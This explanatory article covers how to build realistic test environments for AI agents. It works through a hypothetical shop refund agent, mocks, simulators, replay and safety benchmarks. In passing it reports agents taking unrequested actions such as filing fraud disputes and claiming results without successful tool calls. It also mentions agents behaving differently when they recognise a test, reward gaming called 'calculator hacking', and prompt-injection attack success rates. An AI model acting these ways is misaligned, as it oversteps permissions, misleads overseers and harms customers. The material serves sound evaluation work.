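# Realistic Test Environments for AI Agents and the Risk of Real-World Access Too Early

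## Agents, tools and test environments

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate office programs, and need to test them before putting them to work. The test environment is everything an agent can perceive and act on during a test, including tools, data, the network and simulated people. Results from an environment that is too artificial may not hold in real use, but an unproven agent tested in a real environment can harm the people and systems it affects.

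A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent that can read the order database, issue refunds of up to $50 through a payment company and send email. The agent makes about 20 tool calls per case. Researchers already test agents much like this one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates a retailer with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a written policy, and uses a second language model to play the customer. Twenty calls per case is fairly high. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), which extends *τ-bench* to banking, tasks need 9.5 calls on average and some need 33.

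### The agent loop and the harness

A language model by itself only produces text. It can suggest steps, but the user has to carry them out one by one, such as opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With an agent, a program called the harness carries out the steps.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness makes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a final message. Because Codex resends the history every round, each tool result remains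 in the model's input for later rounds unless the harness condenses it.

A test needs further software to set the task, record the run and grade it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the evaluation harness, and calls the program that carries out the model's tool calls the agent harness. "Harness" alone can mean either or both. For grading, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. These can differ. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic also points out that an agent's score always measures the model and its agent harness together. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing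 the system around the model without changing the model itself. So a team that tests a model in one agent harness and deploys it in another has, in effect, tested a different agent from the one it deploys.

### How agents reach other services

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from others, with a fixed format for each request and its reply. *Create a refund*, from the payment company Stripe, documents one such request. A shop's software sends the identifier of the original card charge and, for a partial refund, an amount in cents. Stripe sends back a record with the refund's identifier, the amount and a status such as "succeeded".

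An agent can reach a service in several ways. In function calling, the developer gives the model each tool's name, description and parameters. The model produces the name of the tool to call and values for its parameters, and the harness turns them into an API request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes this step so that a service can publish its tools once for any compatible agent to find and call. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to the project's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some agents instead have a shell, a text command line that can run any program on the machine. Others control a browser or a whole desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing.

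How an agent acts largely determines how much its test environment has to contain. If the agent can only make function calls, the developer knows every kind of action it can take and needs one stand-in for each tool. If the agent uses a shell or a browser, the developer has no complete list of possible actions, so the environment has to respond sensibly to whatever command or click the agent tries.

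### One refund, call by call

Suppose a customer writes that a $38 lamp from a $90 order arrived cracked and asks for a refund. A competent agent might handle the request like this.

| Call | What the agent does | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the customer's message | None |
| 2–3 | Finds the customer's record by email address; checks name and postcode | None |
| 4–7 | Reads the order list, the order, the lamp's entry and the delivery record | None |
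| 8–10 | Searches the refund policy and opens two pages of it | None |
| 11–12 | Looks up the card charge and any earlier refunds | None |
| 13 | Emails the customer, proposing $38 back to the card and asking for a yes | **A person receives an email** |
| 14 | Reads the reply | None |
| 15 | Checks the charge again | None |
| 16 | Requests the refund | **$38 leaves the shop's account** |
| 17 | Reads the refund's status | None |
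| 18 | Emails a confirmation | **A person receives a second email** |
| 19–20 | Checks that the email went out; reads the order once more | None |

A side effect is a change that an agent's action makes outside the model. Only three of the 20 calls have a side effect that matters here, though a call that only reads data can still expose a customer's private information. The identity check and the request for confirmation follow the retail policy of τ-bench, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces. Under that policy, the agent must first identify the customer, then list the details of any consequential change and get explicit confirmation before making it.

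Call 16 can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. If the agent leaves out the amount, Stripe refunds the whole $90 unless another control enforces the agent's much lower limit. If the agent repeats the request, perhaps because the first reply was slow, Stripe can refund a second $38, since it accepts partial refunds until the whole charge has been refunded. If the agent gives "fraudulent" as the reason, Stripe also adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists.

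A March post from the MCP project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four labels for tools: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. An unlabelled tool counts as risky on all four. The labels are only hints. A service can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so a test team has to check for itself what each call does.

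### Production, staging and sandbox

Software engineers call the real systems, data and users "production". "Staging" is a separate installation, set up to resemble production, where a team tests a new version shortly before release.

"Sandbox" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Generally, it means an isolated computing environment meant to contain the effects of whatever runs in it. Payment companies use the word for a practice account. According to Stripe's *Sandboxes*, card networks do not process the payments a developer creates there. According to Paddle's *Sandbox*, developers should connect to the practice account during development and staging and keep the live account for real payments.

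An agent can be inside the first kind of sandbox and outside the second. Codex's sandbox, for example, applies only to its own shell tool, and tools provided through MCP have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin explains. The shop could run its agent in a sealed container and still pay out real money if the refund tool held the key to the live Stripe account.

### Why an agent is harder to test than ordinary software

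A programmer writes every path through a conventional refund program, so the same order produces the same steps and a tester can check each branch. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this deterministic behaviour with that of agents, which are probabilistic and act differently as their surroundings change. Nobody writes an agent's path in advance, and it may include steps that nobody requested. Sierra found that many models carried out the expected actions correctly but then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

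The path can also change between two runs of the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, running each set-up ten times on 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Results varied even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model always pick its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word).

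In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning matched for 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. The study used three open-weight models well behind today's best, so the exact spread may not carry over to stronger models. The mechanism should still apply, because each new token depends on all the text before it.

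Tool replies are part of that text, so their details matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes in robustness the ability to cope with changes that keep the meaning the same, such as reordered fields, a different date format or a renamed parameter. Replies that conflict with earlier information are more worrying. According to *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), some of them can make an agent more likely to make a call that changes something when it would otherwise have read again. In the shop example, the agent might issue a refund when it should have checked the charge again.

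In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same tasks with and without one small flaw in the request, the procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Every task remained solvable. All ten models did worse with the flaw on both sets of tasks, losing an average of 22 percent of their score on one and 26 percent on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 6 and 13 percent, and Claude Opus 5 lost 16 and 12 percent. Each task ran only once per condition, so any single failure could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain declines in all 20 comparisons.

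Giving a tool a false description did the most harm in the one model that the team examined for this. It cut success by 21 points, compared with about 5 for removing a tool or adding a fake one, probably because a false description triggers no error message. The groups were small, with around 20 edits each. In a separate audit of 30 failures by another model, 27 contained no remark that anything might be wrong. Xu and colleagues give an example close to the shop's business: an outdated policy document leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund that the current rules forbid.

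### From fully imitated to fully live

Now suppose the shop tests its agent with only imitated tools, and the refund tool replies "succeeded" to every request. The agent may score 100 percent without encountering a charge that someone has already refunded, and a duplicate request gets the same reply as a correct one. Anthropic lists this as a general weakness of automated tests, which "can create false confidence" when they do not match real usage. The value of a good score depends on the environment's fidelity, meaning how closely its responses to the agent's actions match those of production.

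With live tools, the replies are correct by definition, but the agent's first mistake pays out real money or sends a message to a real customer. Live tools also make it hard to repeat a test, which is necessary because an agent's behavior varies from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of their benchmark. The lamp case cannot be run nine times on a real charge, because each run starts from the state the last one left. The first run refunds $38, and the second may refund another $38. The third then gets an error, because only $14 of the $90 remains.

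Between these extremes lie several compromises.

| Option | What answers the agent's calls | In the refund example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully imitated | A language model, simple code or a recording | Invented orders; refunds that exist only as replies | Replies may differ from the real service's |
| Working copies | Functioning services with their own data, which the team can reset | A copied order database, a payment sandbox, a mail server that delivers to nobody | Copies lack some of production's data and behaviour |
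| Live reading, imitated writing | Production for reads, stand-ins for side effects | Real orders, pretend refunds and emails | Exposes real customers' data; reads and writes can disagree |
| Live with limits | Production, under caps or human approval | Real refunds on a few cases, with an employee approving each | Mistakes can still reach real customers |
| Fully live | Production | Real refunds and emails with no check | The first mistake is a real one |

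Even a provider's own practice system can be incomplete. Stripe tells developers that its older test mode is not meant to represent every type of object in the live service. The mixed option has a less obvious flaw, which is that simulated and real calls can contradict each other. If the agent makes a simulated refund at call 16 and checks its status with the real payment company at call 17, the company will have no record of it. A sensible agent might then try the refund again, and the test would blame the agent for a problem the environment caused.

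A team makes this choice separately for each tool, usually through a small setting such as an address or an access key. One wrong setting is enough to make a simulated test act on real systems, and in 2026 tests at several AI developers reached other companies' real systems.

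## What makes a test environment realistic

A test environment's fidelity depends on how closely its behavior matches the real system's. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a task can run without trouble in a simulator whose API or workflow differs from the real one. The shop's imitation refund tool also has low fidelity, because it returns "succeeded" for every request.

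Perceived realism, meaning how far the agent takes its environment to be real, is separate from fidelity, and raising it does not raise fidelity. A fake shop can be convincing even if its refund tool approves everything, and an exact copy of a real shop's software can be recognisable as a test because it has a customer called Test User. Perceived realism still matters because agents may act differently when they recognise a test. The survey describes one measure of it, the Web Turing Score, for which a language model tries to tell real environments from synthesized ones.

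Visual likeness matters only to an agent that sees the screen. The shop's agent makes function calls, so a perfect copy of the payment company's dashboard would not make its test more realistic. A few lines of code that keep a running balance for each charge and refuse any refund above it would help a lot. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of command-line agents, applies a similar standard in its grading instructions, under which stand-in code can be faithful if it preserves the causal mechanism and what the agent can observe.

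Difficulty is also separate from realism. A test in which every customer is a fraudster is harder than a normal day at the shop, but less realistic.

A test environment can match production in some respects but not others, so a team should separately check its interface, data, tasks, people and how it changes over time.

### Interface

The interface is how a service receives and answers requests, including formats, error messages, permissions and rate limits (caps on requests per period). Suppose the shop gives its agent an administrator's key in testing and a restricted key in production. The agent passes every test, then fails at call 7 in production because the restricted key cannot open delivery records. Mohammadi and colleagues list role-based permissions among the business requirements that research on agents often overlooks.

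In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of the tools of apps such as Slack and Instagram, and found that documentation often omits implicit constraints and error handling. They therefore deliberately sent the real services invalid requests, with missing fields, wrong types, out-of-range values or contradictory settings, and recorded the replies.

Silent errors are especially hard to catch. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports two in its own simulated database. When an agent used query syntax that the database did not support, it got back an empty list with no error message, as if nothing matched. When an agent misspelled a field name, the database ignored the filter and returned every record. With the first fault, the shop's agent would tell a customer with a broken lamp that she had never ordered one, and the test would count this as the agent's mistake.

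### Data

Production data is usually larger and messier than test data, and some of its records contradict each other. A test database might hold one customer named Maria Lopez, with one lamp order. The production database might hold eleven accounts under that name, two of them belonging to the same woman, and a lamp order that the warehouse lists as delivered and the courier lists as lost. An agent that picks the first matching account and trusts the first record it finds would pass the test but could refund the wrong person in production.

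The database in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* also had two faults of this kind. Every portfolio an agent looked up had the same plausible figures, so agents could not detect their own errors. Records were also in the order a program had generated them, so a broad query returned the fifty most compliant ones, and agents could never reach the records they were supposed to leave alone. This second fault caused no test to fail, and the researchers found it only by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent. They threw out 51 runs in all and now make fifteen checks on the environment before collecting data.

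### Change over time

Most environments assume that nothing changes between the agent's observation and its next action, according to *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025). In the lamp case, an employee might refund the $38 by hand after the agent checks the charge at call 15 but before it requests the refund at call 16. A static test cannot include that event. The survey describes fixing this by giving the environment its own clock and letting other people's actions happen independently of the agent's.

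Delays matter even when nobody else is acting. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran matched scenarios in a smart-home simulator and in a real home. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator. In the real home, a camera recorded 42 failures lasting under a second, in which the light had not yet changed when it was checked. A television's reported state was also wrong for at least about 160 seconds after someone switched the set on. Payments take longer to update than lights, but the same problem arises. A refund can be pending when the agent checks it and fail the next day.

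### Tasks

Test cases should resemble the requests the agent will get. Employees who write cases for the shop's agent tend to write one clear request per message, with the order number included. Real customers send two complaints at once, attach a photograph and give last year's order number.

The best evidence on which test cases to use comes from chat models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for OpenAI to predict how a new model would misbehave after release. One used difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The other took a uniform sample of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. For categories of misbehaviour that both methods covered, when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the sampled conversations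 correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding rare failures, but they don't reliably predict how often failures will happen.

Test cases written by a program can also contain errors. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) audited 945 synthetic tasks and found that the stored solution contradicted the request in 360 of them. One cause was that the program picked values such as the product or date again when it wrote the solution, instead of reusing those in the request.

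### People

A simulated customer answers at once, supplies the order number and agrees when the agent proposes $38. A real customer may answer a different question, demand the full $90 or never reply. If the shop tests its agent only with such cooperative simulated customers, it will not learn whether the agent gives in to pressure.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customer, using the same agent and the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that the agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage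 points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

The choice of simulated customer may matter less for comparing agents. When *GAUGE* (2026) swapped one simulated customer for another and kept the same agents and tasks, the average score fell from 0.32 to 0.21, but the ranking of 25 agents stayed much the same. A shop could therefore use a simulated customer to choose between two agents, but it would have little idea how often either would fail with real people.

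### How small differences add up

A simple bound shows why small errors in an environment matter more in long tasks. Start with a single reply. Given everything that has happened so far, production would answer the agent's next call according to some probability distribution P, and the test environment would answer according to Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any set of replies A:

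d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Suppose the real payment service times out on 1 percent of refund requests and otherwise replies "succeeded", while the imitation always replies "succeeded". The distance between them is 0.01. This is also the smallest probability that the two replies differ if they are drawn together and each keeps its own distribution. One way to reach this minimum is to roll a 100-sided die for each request and have the real service time out only on a 1, while the imitation replies "succeeded" on every roll.

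We assume that the distance is at most ε for every call the agent might make, whatever has happened before. We also assume that the same agent runs on the same case in both environments, and that the same random numbers determine its choices.

1. Both runs start from the same text, so the agent makes the same first call in each.
2. The two replies match with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. If they match, both runs still contain the same text, so the second call is the same, and its replies again match with probability at least 1 − ε.
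4. After T calls, the runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^T.

Identical runs have identical outcomes. Only runs that have parted can make an outcome more or less common in production than in the test, so for any outcome

|chance in production − chance in the test| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

| Largest difference per reply (ε) | Calls (T) | Largest difference in any outcome |
|---|---|---|
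| 0.01 | 20 | 18.2% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.1% |

If the shop's agent pays twice in 1 percent of test cases and ε is 0.01, the bound allows double payments in up to 19.2 percent of real cases, which is 18.2 points above the test rate. Making every reply ten times more faithful cuts that gap to about 2 points, but making the task ten times as long brings it back to about 18.

This is a worst case, which the timeout example would reach only if each of the 20 calls had a 1 percent chance of timing out and every timeout led to a double payment. An agent that checks the refund's status before retrying would do far better. Many differences between replies don't affect what the agent does, and others cancel out.

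The assumption behind the bound is also demanding, because it covers every possible history. If an imitated tool always approves a duplicate refund that the real tool would refuse, it is certain to differ from production at that point, so ε is 1 and the bound allows any result. Knowing how often the agent reaches that point can give a tighter limit. If this is the only faulty reply and the agent reaches it in 0.5 percent of cases, outcomes can differ by at most 0.5 percentage points.

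Measuring ε is hard. A reply depends on what came before it, so each comparison needs both systems in the same state. Comparing refunds means moving real money. Replies also contain identifiers and timestamps that never match, so someone has to decide which differences count. Even if a service always gives the same answer in the same state, a team needs about 300 matched calls with no mismatches to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent differ, and about 3,000 to be as confident that fewer than 0.1 percent do. Those figures hold only for the kinds of calls the team sampled, and an agent may make others.

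### Whether realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 benchmarks from 2023 to early 2026 by the fidelity of their environments. Of these, 34 were sandboxed (isolated environments with real or structured tool interfaces), four were containerized (real tools in isolated containers), one was live, and one used a language model to invent the tools' replies. They concluded that benchmarks with higher fidelity consistently report more unsafe behaviour. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety, a containerized benchmark in which harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 percent of tasks, with ToolEmu, the benchmark with invented replies, at 23.9 percent.

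The comparison is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere Li and colleagues say that 23.9 percent is the failure rate of ToolEmu's safest agent, while 50 to 86 percent is a range across models. The higher figures come from *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), which counted only tasks in which the agent reached the danger and so excluded the 35 to 49 percent that failed earlier. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and grading.

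Differences in grading alone could explain much of the gap. Across all request types, a language model judge rated 49 to 73 percent of the OpenAgentSafety runs unsafe, depending on the agent, while programs that checked the environment's final state rated 32 to 52 percent unsafe. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, the judge rated 36 percent unsafe and human annotators rated 72 percent unsafe.

There are also clear counterexamples. Li and colleagues class Agent-SafetyBench as sandboxed, yet the agents tested on it behaved safely only 30.4 percent of the time on average. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tools and conversations of at most four turns, but 47.1 percent of runs were judged unsafe on average, with several models above 70 percent.

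A test by Li and colleagues supports the claim better. They ran the same models on two benchmarks of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. On AgentDojo, which they class as containerized, attacks succeeded 40 to 100 percent of the time. On InjecAgent, which they class as sandboxed, attacks almost never succeeded against 11 of the 12 models. The difference is striking because both benchmarks use rule-based grading. But the attacks and tasks differed, and in another table they describe AgentDojo's environment as a simulation of tool use.

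Realism can also make an agent look safer, because an agent that cannot log in to a realistic website never reaches the confidential file it might have leaked. More capable agents get further, so rates of unsafe behaviour in realistic environments may rise as models improve, even if their judgement stays the same.

Few studies change only the environment, and their results are mixed. Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with simulated and with real tools, and counted how often they reported a result without a successful tool call. The rate was 13.8 percent with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In most of the pairs that differed, the two runs had diverged before any tool ran. *ANCHOR* (2026) let an auditing model, which tries to provoke unsafe behaviour, add realistic files, project settings and internal applications to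 an agent's environment. Its results suggest that this brought out more safety failures. The additions also gave the auditor more ways to provoke a failure, so realism may not explain the whole increase.

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of the environment most cleanly. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment, so that only the surrounding system differed. That difference explained most of their largest prediction errors. The worst error was for calculator hacking, their name for a way of gaming the model's training reward. They predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it occurred in 35.2, or 21 times the predicted rate. The absolute gap was only about 0.03 percentage points. An environment can therefore be accurate enough to predict common outcomes and still produce badly wrong estimates of rare harms.

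To interpret a score from a crude environment, a team has to find out which part of the environment is unrealistic and whether the agent's behaviour depends on it. The team cannot correct the score by adding a fixed margin, because the evidence does not support a general rule that more realism raises the measured rate of unsafe behaviour.

### Whether more fidelity is always better

Realistic test environments take time to build and run. Li and colleagues estimate that a test takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu and about 8 hours with a real sandbox. The quicker test is probably better for the first hundred versions of the shop's instructions to its agent, since it will catch an agent that never checks the customer's identity.

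Realism also conflicts with repeatability. Live tools change over time, as *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) notes, and some benchmarks store replies so that every agent gets the same ones. Stored replies make comparisons fairer, but they remove the changes that cause some real failures. A team may want to use stored replies to compare versions and a changing environment to look for the failures that stored replies miss.

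Sometimes a less faithful environment is more informative. If one refund request in 1,000 times out in production, a faithful test of 100 requests has a 90 percent chance of containing no timeout. The shop would learn more about how its agent handles timeouts by making every test request time out. Suppose the agent pays twice in 30 percent of those cases. Since only one request in 1,000 times out in production, that implies about 3 double payments per 10,000 refunds. The shop would have needed tens of thousands of faithful runs to estimate that rate directly.

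Privacy is the most serious objection to copying production data. The copy contains customers' names, addresses and purchases, often on a system with weaker protection than the original. Each record the agent reads also enters its transcript, and may go to the company that runs the model and to a second model that grades the result. A team should replace the email addresses even if it keeps everything else, so that test messages can't reach real customers.

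Replacing personal details makes a test environment somewhat less realistic. Wang and colleagues put fake values in sensitive fields such as phone numbers. The shop would have to use the same fake value everywhere a detail appears. If a customer's email address were replaced with different values in the customer and order tables, the agent's identity check would fail for a reason that does not exist in production. Free text is harder to anonymise because a message about a lamp may mention an illness or a neighbour's name. Even without a name, a postcode, a date and an unusual purchase may together identify someone.

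Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Software first removed account identifiers and identifiable information, and the team excluded temporary chats and business customers. These limits protect people, but they also mean the estimates apply best to the remaining traffic. When the team used WildChat, a public set of conversations, the predictions were weaker but still informative. For the shop, invented records that reproduce the real database's flaws, such as duplicate accounts and conflicting delivery dates, would avoid most of the privacy risk.

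How realistic a test environment must be depends on the decision it informs. If developers are choosing between two versions of an agent, the environment only has to rank them correctly. If they are estimating how many refunds will go wrong, it has to produce the right rate, and the only way to check that rate is to compare it with the one in production. Comparing two simulators is a poor substitute. Zhan and colleagues added a second simulator to their smart-home study, and its results never conflicted with the first's because both missed the same things.

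*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, describes SureSim, a robotics method that combines many simulated runs with a few cases run both in simulation and in reality. The paired cases show how well simulated results predict real ones, and the method uses this to estimate real performance with a margin of error. When the two are only weakly related, extra simulated runs add no precision. The shop could do something similar by running its agent on 50 cases in both the test environment and production, with an employee approving each real refund.

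## Tools imitated by a model, by code or by a recording

An imitated tool has no working service behind it. The harness sends each of the agent's calls to a stand-in, which returns text in the format the agent expects. That text can come from a language model, a few lines of code or a recording of the real service. In ToolSimulator, from Strands Agents, a developer marks a function for simulation and can leave its body empty, because the software intercepts each call before it reaches the function. The shop could therefore test its agent before connecting anything to the payment company.

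### ToolEmu and its 31 percent

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues first posted in 2023, pioneered the use of a language model to imitate tools in safety tests. GPT-4 read each tool's description and wrote a reply the tool might have given. A language model then judged whether the agent had behaved safely. Li and colleagues count 36 toolkits with 311 tools in ToolEmu, and 144 test cases in nine categories of risk.

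People then reviewed failures that ToolEmu had flagged and accepted 68.8 percent of them as real-world risks. The other 31.2 percent were false alarms. Li and colleagues call this share a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a test flags 100 of 1,000 runs and 31 of those flags are wrong. If the other 900 runs were all safe, the test wrongly flagged 31 of 931 safe runs, or 3.3 percent.

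The figure also doesn't account for failures that ToolEmu missed. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the safest agent's 23.9 percent failure rate by 0.688 and conclude that its real rate is about 16 percent. That calculation removes the false alarms without adding the missed failures, and it assumes that false alarms are equally common for every agent. Zhang (2026) adds in *MIRAGE*, a study of simulated business services, that ToolEmu's replies were checked only for plausibility and never compared with a real service's replies.

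### Inside a simulator built on a language model

Newer simulators mostly differ from ToolEmu in what they give the model. *PhGPO*'s simulator (2026) builds its prompt from the task, the user's request, recent tool calls, the tool's name and description, and the arguments of the current call. The prompt instructs the model to output only the tool's reply, and the simulator deletes any introduction the model adds anyway. Other simulators include a stored state, which lists the facts that are true at that point in the test. For the refund at call 16, the prompt might contain the following:

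| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Return only what the payment service would return |
| Tool specification | Takes a charge identifier and an optional amount in cents; returns a refund identifier, the amount and a status |
| Stored state | The charge was $90; nothing refunded so far |
| Earlier calls | The charge lookups at calls 11 and 15, with their replies |
| Current call | Refund 3,800 cents |

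The specification gives the format of the reply but may omit the service's rules, such as what happens when a refund is larger than the remaining balance. The model then fills in the missing rules from its general knowledge. *SynthTools* (2025) splits the work into two steps to make the replies more reliable. The model first checks the parameters and returns an error if any are missing or wrong. If the call passes, the model writes a reply using the stored state. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) also gives the model a reference run of the task as an example of how the tools should respond.

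Memory is harder to get right, because a simulator without a database can account for an earlier refund only if the refund appears in its prompt. *PhGPO* shortens the history of calls, and Zhang's system keeps the last 20 requests and replies. If a refund drops out of that history, the model may respond as if the charge had never been refunded. Storing the state separately and updating it after every call avoids this, provided the updates are correct. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for checking consistency: a record that the agent reads twice should stay the same unless an action in between changed it.

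Finally, a grader decides whether the run went well. Jia and colleagues use two graders. One is code that records whether the agent called a tool on a list of unsafe tools, and the other is a language model that reads the full record of the run and labels it safe or unsafe. Neither can check a real bank account, so if the simulated tool wrongly reports that a payment was made, the grader will usually count it as made.

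Using one model for every role makes such errors harder to notice. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a single free model with 8 billion parameters writes the tasks, plays the user, imitates the tools and judges the result. If that model gives wrong replies about refunds when imitating a tool, it may also accept them when judging the result.

### Mocks written as code

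A mock is a small piece of code that stands in for a service. This one is an illustration that imitates the refund request and leaves out most of what a payment company does.

```python
charges = {"ch_lamp": {"paid": 9000, "refunded": 0}}  # cents
refunds = []

def create_refund(charge, amount=None):
    if charge not in charges:
        return {"error": "no such charge"}
    c = charges[charge]
    left = c["paid"] - c["refunded"]
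    if amount is None:        # no amount: refund all that is left
        amount = left
    if amount <= 0 or amount > left:
        return {"error": "amount not available on this charge"}
    c["refunded"] += amount
    refund = {"id": f"re_{len(refunds) + 1}",
              "amount": amount, "status": "succeeded"}
    refunds.append(refund)
    return refund
```

Like the real service, the mock rejects a third $38 refund on the $90 charge, and refunds the remaining balance if the agent omits the amount. It behaves the same way on every run and costs almost nothing to run. The grader can read the list of refunds without relying on what the agent wrote.

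The mock contains only the rules its programmer thought of. It accepts requests from anyone, never times out and never leaves a refund pending. If the programmer doesn't know that the real service refuses refunds on disputed charges, the mock will approve those refunds.

Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by having a language model write the mocks from recorded calls to the real services. People first write valid calls for each tool. Software then expands the set and adds deliberately invalid requests, and the model turns the recorded replies into Python code. The code saves changes between calls, so a calendar event that the agent creates is still there when the agent checks again. The model can still get a rule wrong, but a programmer can read the code and correct the mistake. A model that generates each reply during the test can make a different mistake every time.

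### Recording and replaying real replies

In record and replay, a team saves real requests and their replies, then returns the saved replies during tests. The replies are real, but the agent may make a call that nobody recorded. Suppose the shop recorded an employee looking up a charge by its identifier, and the agent searches for charges by customer instead. The replay software can return an error, return the reply to the most similar recorded call, or have a language model write a new reply.

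If a replay answers an unrecorded request with an error, the agent may conclude that the payment service is down and hand the case to an employee, and the test then counts a sensible approach as a failure. If the replay returns the most similar recorded reply instead, that reply may be wrong in a way that matters. Zhang gives an example from Sock Shop, a demonstration shop whose payment service declines charges above $100. The recordings contained no declined payments, so when a test charged $100.01, the replay approved it.

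In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine all three options. They recorded calls to 993 tools, then measured what happened to 124,765 calls that agents made in later tests.

| What the simulator did | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Returned the recorded reply to an identical call | 33.1% |
| Returned the recorded reply to a call that a model judged equivalent, such as a search for a plural instead of a singular | 18.4% |
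| Had a model write a new reply based on similar recordings | 13.8% |
| Returned an error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues argue that the errors mostly result from bad calls. In failed runs, 66.8 percent of calls differed substantially from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8 percent in successful runs. But an error can make a run fail, so this comparison can't show how many of the rejected calls would have worked on the real service. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent gets an error if it takes a valid path that wasn't recorded.

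*Firefly* also covers only the easier kind of service. Its selection rules kept tools that store no data between calls and need no login, whereas the shop's refund tool stores data and requires a login. Simple replay is especially bad at imitating tools that store data. If the agent requests the same $38 refund twice, both requests match the same recording and return the same refund identifier. A grader that counts distinct identifiers would count one refund where the real service might have made two.

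### How closely imitations match real tools

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as simulators on 400 tool calls. They gave each model the tool's source code and the full stored data from before the call, then compared its prediction with the result of running the code. The models got the resulting data right at least 99 percent of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something.

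Accuracy fell quickly as more items changed. On a larger set of 1,300 calls, the models were right 53 to 81 percent of the time when one item changed, 22 to 39 percent when two changed, and 1 to 6 percent when five did. Even a simple refund changes several things, including the balance and the list of refunds.

On calls that should have made at least three changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got the data wrong. The agent would see a normal confirmation, and the mistake would surface only if a later call depended on the data.

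These scores probably exaggerate the practical problem. Liu and colleagues required an exact match, even for timestamps, which the real tool takes from a clock and no model could predict. The models are also several months behind the best available now. However, letting the same models reason before answering raised the scores only to between 19 and 25 percent.

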